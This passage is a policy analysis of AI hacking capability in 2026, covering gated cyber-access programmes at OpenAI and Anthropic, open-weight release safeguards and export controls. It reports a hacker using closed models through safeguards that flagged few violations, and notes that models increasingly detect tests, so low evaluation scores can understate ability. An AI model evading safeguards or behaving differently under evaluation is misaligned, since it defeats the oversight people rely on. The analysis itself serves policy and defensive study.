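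That argument depends on the fix reaching users quickly. Mozilla repaired hundreds of Firefox bugs in the spring with the help of a closed model, yet in the autumn an open-weight model could still attack every version of Firefox that Epoch tried, partly by reading Mozilla's repairs. More fixes mean fewer flaws in the long run, but attackers can also learn from each fix about a flaw that some users still have. Keeping source code secret provides less protection than it used to, as Anthropic's results on Windows patches show.

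Attackers also have an easier job than defenders. An agent may pay for itself by breaking into one company in a hundred, but a defender who leaves one flaw in a hundred unrepaired may still lose everything. Defenders also have to check that their repairs don't disrupt other systems, as when a hospital makes sure a patch won't stop its scanners. Attackers don't have to check whether an attack will disrupt the target's other systems.

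David Chismon, who is responsible for architecture at the NCSC and co-wrote its November account, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. His reason, Martin reports, is that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's longer-term plan, as FutureScot describes it, includes agents that search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and others that detect and contain intrusions as they happen. In the meantime, Constantin reports, the FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically but to keep human approval for payments.

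Current attacking agents also have weaknesses that defenders can exploit without AI. They are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC cautions that later versions may be stealthier. Limiting how many requests an account can make also slows them down. The NCSC also suggests planting false credentials where no legitimate user would look, which gives early warning and wastes the agent's time and budget. It says good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

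How much open weights affect this balance depends on who the defender is. A large software company with access to the best closed models gains little from GLM-5.3, while its attackers gain a tool that nobody can take away. For a small company or public body without such access, an open-weight model may be the best tool available both to it and to its attackers.

For now, attackers probably gain more than defenders, and their advantage is likely largest where repairs are slowest. A browser maker can protect most of its users within days of finding a flaw. ITPro notes that energy companies and other critical services still run old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, and some are hard or impossible to patch. Their operators can use a model to find the weaknesses, but then have to isolate or replace the equipment, which can take years.

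## Controlled access to the strongest models, and the argument that it is pointless

Some developers try to give defenders an advantage by controlling who can use their strongest models. Under controlled access, only vetted users get a model's full cyber capability, and the developer monitors how they use it. Developers vet people because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team and a thief may ask for the same exploit in the same words. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes, and both changed their terms repeatedly between spring and December 2026.

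### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026, which differed more in what the models refused than in how capable they were. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, though it still blocked requests to steal credentials or attack other people's systems. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could also help with authorised penetration tests. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

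In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, while Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks and gives access to models trained for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. Blue access made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results on these requests. It completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access.

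By the end of November, OpenAI had also kept its newest general models out of Blue:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals only if the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
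| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee anyone a place. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* also lists account security, monitoring and legal attestations as controls.

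GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, has the tightest access terms. OpenAI rates its cyber risk "Critical", up from "High" for earlier models, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Approved customers can reach it only from internet addresses on an agreed list. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. It also outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so approved customers get a more capable model as well as one that refuses less.

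### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

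A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, and opened all three tiers of the new programme to applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
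|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

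The tiers make a large difference to what a model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated multi-stage attacks. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and 34 (68%) succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports almost the same rate, 67.6%, for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. An approved red team (people who attack an organisation's systems with its permission) therefore seems to lose no capability to the safeguards, at least on these ten challenges.

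All three tiers include Mythos models. An individual researcher who shows a photo ID and describes their security work can now apply to use a stronger model than the one Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April, although many more uses are blocked. The price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

In return, members accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some organisations are exempt. People review activity that its automated systems flag. Red Team members must attest to background checks and control of their devices. From 15 December, even Defense members need phishing-resistant logins and can no longer use long-lived access keys. A stolen key would give an attacker the access that vetting is meant to deny. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

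### The defenders' head start

Glasswing is meant to give defenders what Anthropic calls a head start. For a time, they have an ability that most attackers lack and can use it to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that would find the same ones.

Defenders had a head start of about five months, counting from April, which was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. By September, Anthropic was reporting that open-weight models had similar abilities.

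Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches were released, about 7% of the vulnerabilities found. The figures come from only 33 organisations, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

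Progress looks much worse in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has found and reported. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger since it opened. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents the 217 as the whole project's result, which can't be right if partners have released more than 9,300 patches. The ledger probably covers mainly open-source software, while most partners were repairing their own products. It also seems to miss some fixes, because Garrity has found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic.

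Even so, volunteers who maintain open-source projects are not keeping up, and some vulnerability reports waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

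### A model of who gets delayed

A head start is worth having only if it delays attackers more than it delays the defenders who are left out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of that trade-off. It compares four policies: permanent controlled access; a defender-first window, after which everyone gets the weights; immediate release of the weights with safeguards; and immediate release with hardly any. The value *V* of each policy is

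$$V = \int_0^\infty (b_t - H_t)\, e^{-\rho t}\, dt - I$$

Here *b* is the policy's benefit at time *t*, *H* is the expected harm, and ρ is the discount rate. *I* is a one-off penalty, which Commey sets higher for open weights because nobody can recall them.

Withholding a model delays people only until they find a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled model or a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group *i* finds one at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Compared with withholding, immediate release then increases the group's expected ability at time *t* by

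$$\Delta C_i(t) = q_i \, e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group, and the exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. A group that finds substitutes quickly gains little from release and loses little from withholding.

During a defender-first window, chosen defenders have to put their fixes in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders finish at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ<sub>S</sub> and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

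$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sophisticated attackers need six months on average to find a substitute (λ<sub>S</sub> = 2), and defenders outside the programme need two years (λ = 0.5). After a year of withholding, 86% of the attackers have a substitute but only 39% of those defenders do. In this example withholding mainly holds back defenders, because releasing the model at the start would have raised both figures to 100%, a gain of 14 percentage points for the attackers and 61 for the defenders.

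Suppose the developer gives chosen defenders a one-year window. Their chance of finishing in time is 67% if they need three months on average to deploy their fixes, but 18% if they need two years. In the two-year case, keeping the window open indefinitely would raise the chance only to 20%, so speeding up repairs would help far more than extending the window.

This does not make release the better policy, because a third group, opportunistic attackers, has few ways to get a substitute and so gains almost the full benefit of a release. In Commey's model, permanent control does best when these attackers would do severe damage and sophisticated ones are slow to find substitutes. With Commey's baseline numbers, which are also illustrative, a defender-first window comes out slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards are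 best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3% and permanent control in 18.3%. But the share for permanent control rises to 32.3% when Commey widens the range of assumptions and falls to 7.7% when he narrows it, so the shares are weak evidence about which policy is right.

The model also doesn't fit the present case exactly. It assumes that each group searches for a substitute independently, but attackers and defenders can download a new open-weight model on the same day. Attackers then gain an advantage only if they put it to use faster or have other means of access, such as theft and illegal resellers. The model also assumes that every alternative to controlled access ends with the weights being published, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are deciding how widely to offer access to models that stay on their servers. The reasoning about delay still applies to that decision, because each additional defender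 they admit is one fewer who has to wait.

### Is gating moot?

The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare, 2026), Uren took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from criminals. He calls that effort "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and company systems.

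The full case against gating, as critics of the access programmes might put it, needs four premises: open-weight models will match today's closed models within months, small teams can close whatever gap remains, attackers will use the results, and defenders can't do much in the meantime. Uren relies mostly on the progress of open-weight models and their use by attackers. Garrity's figures best support the claim about defenders.

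Events since June have mostly supported the premise about timing, and most estimates put the lag between four and seven months. But developers restrict access to their newest models, and those keep improving. By the time GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview at browser exploits, closed models were completing far more multi-stage attacks. Each new closed model gives vetted users another head start, which may be worth having even if it is short. A critic can reply that many targets don't get any harder to attack. Once a downloadable model can break into a clinic's old server, a better model restricted to vetted users protects the clinic only if someone uses it there. That reply is convincing for neglected systems but less so for browsers and operating systems, whose makers can use each new model to repair them again.

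The claim about small teams is the weakest of the four. The models that the Feyospace team trained still trailed unmodified open-weight models from larger developers, and none of the team's models escaped the browser sandbox on ExploitBench. Critics of gating barely need this claim, because large developers such as Z.AI and DeepSeek publish strong models themselves. Small groups may still matter because they can adapt those models to particular targets, as Britain's NCSC has seen Russian groups do for intelligence work.

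In discussing whether attackers will use open-weight models, Uren describes a hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. Both models are closed, but Uren argues that by June the hacker could have done the same with Qwen 3.6 running on his own machine. Uren is probably right, because the hacking was routine, and the NCSC has since named cheap open models as one reason attacks rose in the autumn.

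Routine break-ins may not need a frontier model, but the restrictions on Mythos are meant to limit access to rarer skills, such as writing a new browser exploit. There is little public evidence so far of criminals using open-weight models for such work. Uren also concludes from the case that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. That is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but it also supports vetting, since identity documents and proof of authorisation can help supply the missing context. Some criminals will lie their way in, but they will leave more evidence than someone with an anonymous account.

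The best-supported claim is that defenders cannot use the interval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* quotes Jeff Williams, founder of the software security group OWASP, as saying that AI finds flaws on an industrial scale while most organisations "still remediate at human speed". CyberScoop cites a joint report by OWASP and two other industry bodies, which concluded that organisations were likely to be overwhelmed in the near term.

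OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel is the best counterexample. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, relaying other outlets, reports that the researchers also prepared patches, that the owners have patched the flaws, and that the work cost $1.2 million. That is less than $1,300 per vulnerability. A developer that sends a tested repair with each report leaves maintainers much less to do, and no open-source project could easily have paid for this work itself.

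A kernel patch still has to reach the machines that run the kernel. Where that takes years, as it does for much old equipment, the defenders are like the slow group in the numerical example, and even a very long head start would help them little.

The argument shows that gating cannot be the main protection for long, but not that it is pointless. Even if all four premises are true, vetting can still keep the newest abilities from opportunistic attackers for some months, and a provider can ban a customer it catches misusing the model. Whether this delay is worthwhile depends largely on how many legitimate defenders the programmes turn away.

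### Firms and countries left outside

Hugging Face had this problem in July, when OpenAI's models were attacking it. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix it. Approval in advance would help, but a company that first applies on the day of an attack may have to wait for a decision.

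The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers with Blue access complain that its limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is reasonable for anyone who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Blue lifts some restrictions on GPT-6 Sol, but a downloadable DeepSeek model came close to the Daybreak version of GPT-6 Sol in tests reported by Wired. The complaint is weaker for reviewing code or installing known fixes, since ordinary customers can already use the newest models for that.

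The entry rules also favour established firms. To get Red Team Access, a penetration-testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar proof has to show Anthropic that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and has done recent work for clients. A new firm can't qualify in its first year unless it has one of the other proofs, such as a recent CVE credit. Under the programme, security companies also can't yet sell products in which customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building Mythos into existing security tools. This would help organisations without their own specialists, but they would depend on whichever vendors Anthropic approves.

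A more serious worry for governments outside the United States is that Washington can cut off their access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

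Since the episode, a foreign power company that builds its defences around Mythos has to plan for losing access overnight, and the US government takes part in reviewing any application it makes for Specialized Access. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. But they expect it to grow as models improve, and they doubt that more than a handful of countries could train their own frontier models.

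They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models, which nobody can revoke, as a hedge. GLM-5.3 is a far better fallback than anything available a year earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski warn, however, that this hedge carries more political risk than people commonly assume. The strongest open-weight models come from China, so a country that relies on them also depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing the weights of their best models, and on governments to let them.

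## Limits on what is released as open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer vet who uses the model, so it has to address the model's hacking ability before release. It can test how dangerous others could make the model, leave hacking material out of the training data, or withhold the weights. Governments can also intervene before release, as China proposed to do in October 2026.

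### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers used to estimate the risk of an open-weight model mainly by checking how often it refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide when anyone can retrain the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

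OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could gather training data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This roughly describes a well-funded independent team. To be cautious, OpenAI used its own best training methods.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to hack, on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, mostly at high-school and university level. The model had a command line and a web browser, with sites that contained solutions blocked. The researchers kept professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges for the final test.

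The training raised the model's score on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The score stayed below that of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered well short of its "High" level of cyber risk. On the ranges, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The other techniques Wallace and colleagues tried, including imitation of another OpenAI model's successes, added at most four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be detected.

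Biology scores improved much more, mostly because the retrained model stopped refusing and could search the web. Neither change helped much with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and web pages helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising ideas too early. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

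### What such a test would have to cover now

Further training can add much more to the models of 2026. Z.AI showed this with GLM-5.3, which it built from the same base model as GLM-5.2 but which is far better at exploits. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another company with similar resources might have managed something similar, and a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to anticipate this. Wallace and colleagues attributed their own result to gpt-oss's general clumsiness, which may explain the change. If they were right, practice at hacking should help more in models that can already manage long tasks.

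A test today would need far more practice material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their 264 challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The Feyospace team had tens of thousands of practice environments, so a developer that trained on a few hundred challenges would underestimate what even a small group could do. The developer should also train the tested model with the best open-weight teacher models, because an attacker could do the same.

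The final evaluation would also have to move from capture-the-flag challenges to developing browser exploits and attacking whole networks, with token budgets as large as a determined attacker could afford.

Tse and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score may not reflect a model's ability. They also cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models get larger. They recommend that developers retest a model whenever its training data, training methods, tools or release plan changes materially.

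Judging by what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning, a serious attempt to train a trillion-parameter model for hacking could cost millions of dollars. Tests also can't cover training methods that people invent after the weights are released, so the developer has to leave a margin for them.

A developer also has to choose what to compare the result with. Wallace and colleagues put more weight than OpenAI had before on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already public, but they warned against relying on it alone. Each release in a series can add little, while the series as a whole takes open-weight models to a dangerous level. To prevent that, a developer needs an absolute limit too.

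### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding, according to The Indian Express. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

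The removal lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failures. The Next Web reports that the model's predecessor scored 33%. By that measure, Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made, but still published a model that is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Part of the reason may be that the removal began late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber material from the reinforcement-learning tasks and from mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training. If Moonshot left the pre-training data alone, the model had already been trained on a lot of security text. The larger reason is probably general coding skill, which Anthropic also credits for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Moonshot deliberately kept that skill, and a model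 needs much of it both to fix ordinary bugs and to find vulnerabilities.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commitment is weak if the frontier includes closed models, because an open-weight model that trails the best closed one by a few months would always satisfy it, even if it were much more dangerous than any model people could already download.

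### Whether later training could restore the skill

Leaving material out of training is a more durable safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. Tse and colleagues call it one of the strongest defences for open weights, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never acquired. They cite studies in which models pre-trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and lost no performance on unrelated tasks.

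Filtering training data should work best where an attacker needs particular facts that are hard to find, but even there a partial filter may do little. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss was pre-trained on about half as much biology-related material as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, but the two did about equally well on biology tests. Hacking is a harder case because the relevant facts are mostly public. As Tse and colleagues note, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it while it works, much as GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published fixes.

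Later training could probably restore most of the hacking skill that Moonshot removed. Training on checked tasks greatly improved OpenAegis and the Feyospace models, and a model that scores 81% already succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, so very few groups could afford to retrain it. Only one group would need to, because it could publish its version for everyone else. To measure how much protection the removal gives, someone would have to retrain the filtered model on hacking tasks and record what it cost to get back to 90.5%.

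The removal also leaves defenders with a less capable tool. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Attackers can choose GLM-5.3 or any other model whose developer made no such cut, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless the others follow.

Developers may eventually be able to limit what they release more precisely. Tse and colleagues describe research on confining chosen abilities to separate parts of a model during pre-training, so that the developer can withhold those parts at release. In principle, a company could publish a good coding model and keep the hacking part for vetted users. Researchers have so far demonstrated this method only in small models, and if hacking is mostly general coding skill, it may be hard to confine to one part.

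### A framework for deciding on release

Under the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, developers should judge weights by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of them through further training. A well-resourced user is one with expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's. In practice, a company would therefore estimate how capable a hacking model it could build from the weights itself.

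The framework considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how much harm society could absorb. Because a developer cannot monitor published weights, an ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. The answer puts the model in one of these zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if people modify the model |
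| Yellow | Releases in stages, or only to vetted researchers and approved users |
| Red | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, more people then got access through Z.AI's service, and Z.AI published the weights last. Staging gives defenders some warning and gives the developer a chance to stop the release. But once the weights are published, attackers have the same model they would have had without staging. For GLM-5.3, the planned interval between announcement and publication was only about two weeks.

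The framework's main weakness is that it leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment" with no formula for combining its four considerations. Two companies could apply it honestly to the same model and reach different answers, and a company under pressure to catch up has a reason to choose the lenient one. The framework is also voluntary, whereas Tse and colleagues note that the EU requires developers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model, possibly an independent team, can become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its abilities or risks.

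### The case for open release

In July 2026, officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3. On 24 July a coalition of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

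The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that restricting open weights would still make people less safe. Attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Many independent teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, as happened with open-source software. Closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be stolen, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. The letter also argues that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that premature restrictions would drive development abroad.

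The attack on Hugging Face and the June order that led Anthropic to disable its best models support much of this, because a company with a downloaded model could have kept working through both. A ban would also have little effect on copies people already have, and attackers would be the least likely to delete theirs.

### The case against it

Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He disputed its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a model might help someone make a virus quickly, but countermeasures would take years.

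The comparison with open-source software is the weakest part of the coalition's case. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it, and users who install the fix are safe from it. With a model that is good at hacking, the danger is the ability itself, and an attacker will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. The argument about defenders is stronger, but for now many defenders install fixes more slowly than attackers can put a new model to use.

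Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell the chips, hosting and software that people use to run open ones. Both also favour rigorous testing, so their policies are closer than they may appear. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says that China would have to take part for this to work. The letter's signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for products that a company can recall, but a laboratory demonstration has to count for open weights, because it is too late to withhold a model once an attacker has used it to cause harm.

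### American rules

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had also not put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies. Congress has focused on which models government bodies and their suppliers may use. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report finding that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of the report's 12 recommendations.

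| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek's technology in federal civilian systems | In force |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Models from ten named Chinese developers, and models derived from them, at the Department of Defense | Proposed, with the final bill still to come |
| China FIREWALL Act | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them, across the federal government | Introduced on 1 October; lapses in January unless Congress passes it |
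| House committees' recommendations | Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure | Not law |

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders could publish the final defence bill within days. The article does not mention section 1651, so it is unclear whether that section will be in the final bill. If it is, it will apply well beyond Chinese companies, because its definition of a derived model includes fine-tuning and distillation. OpenAegis, the Feyospace models and alias3-micro all started from Alibaba's Qwen, so they would probably count as derived models.

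These measures may protect the government from hidden flaws in foreign software and from depending on a foreign supplier, but they do almost nothing about hacking with open-weight models. As Amodei points out, a ban on use by American businesses does not affect the people who would misuse the models.

Restricting the weights is harder. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the rule covered only closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with strong encryption, whose export the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. Those controls failed because people could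 copy and share the software at almost no cost.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the clearest chokepoint is chips. The rule that withdrew the 2025 controls also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It took effect immediately, and the defence bill is expected to add further limits on chips. These controls could slow the next generation of Chinese models, but they cannot affect models that are already public.

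### China's draft export controls

China's decisions matter more for open weights because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that 23 of the additions concern AI. The commerce ministry said that criminals or hostile groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure and defence systems.

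China's planned export rules would require a developer to get a licence to export a model's weights if the model used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, had more than two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data", a broad legal category. The Indian Express reports that separate provisions would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

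A model's size is a poor guide to its hacking ability. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the draft's computing threshold and that only four had at least two trillion parameters. Those four include Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, which was much better at exploits. The draft would cover GLM-5.3 only through the top-ten rule, which is vague enough to give officials a lot of discretion.

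The draft does not seem intended to end open release. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source AI development, which would let companies export once they had registered the exports. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, whereas a safety rule should encourage them to wait.

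The month-long comment period ended in mid-November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. In the meantime, companies have to register covered exports in advance, though it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as a covered export. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the proposed size limit, about a week after the draft appeared. Its weights became public on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments.
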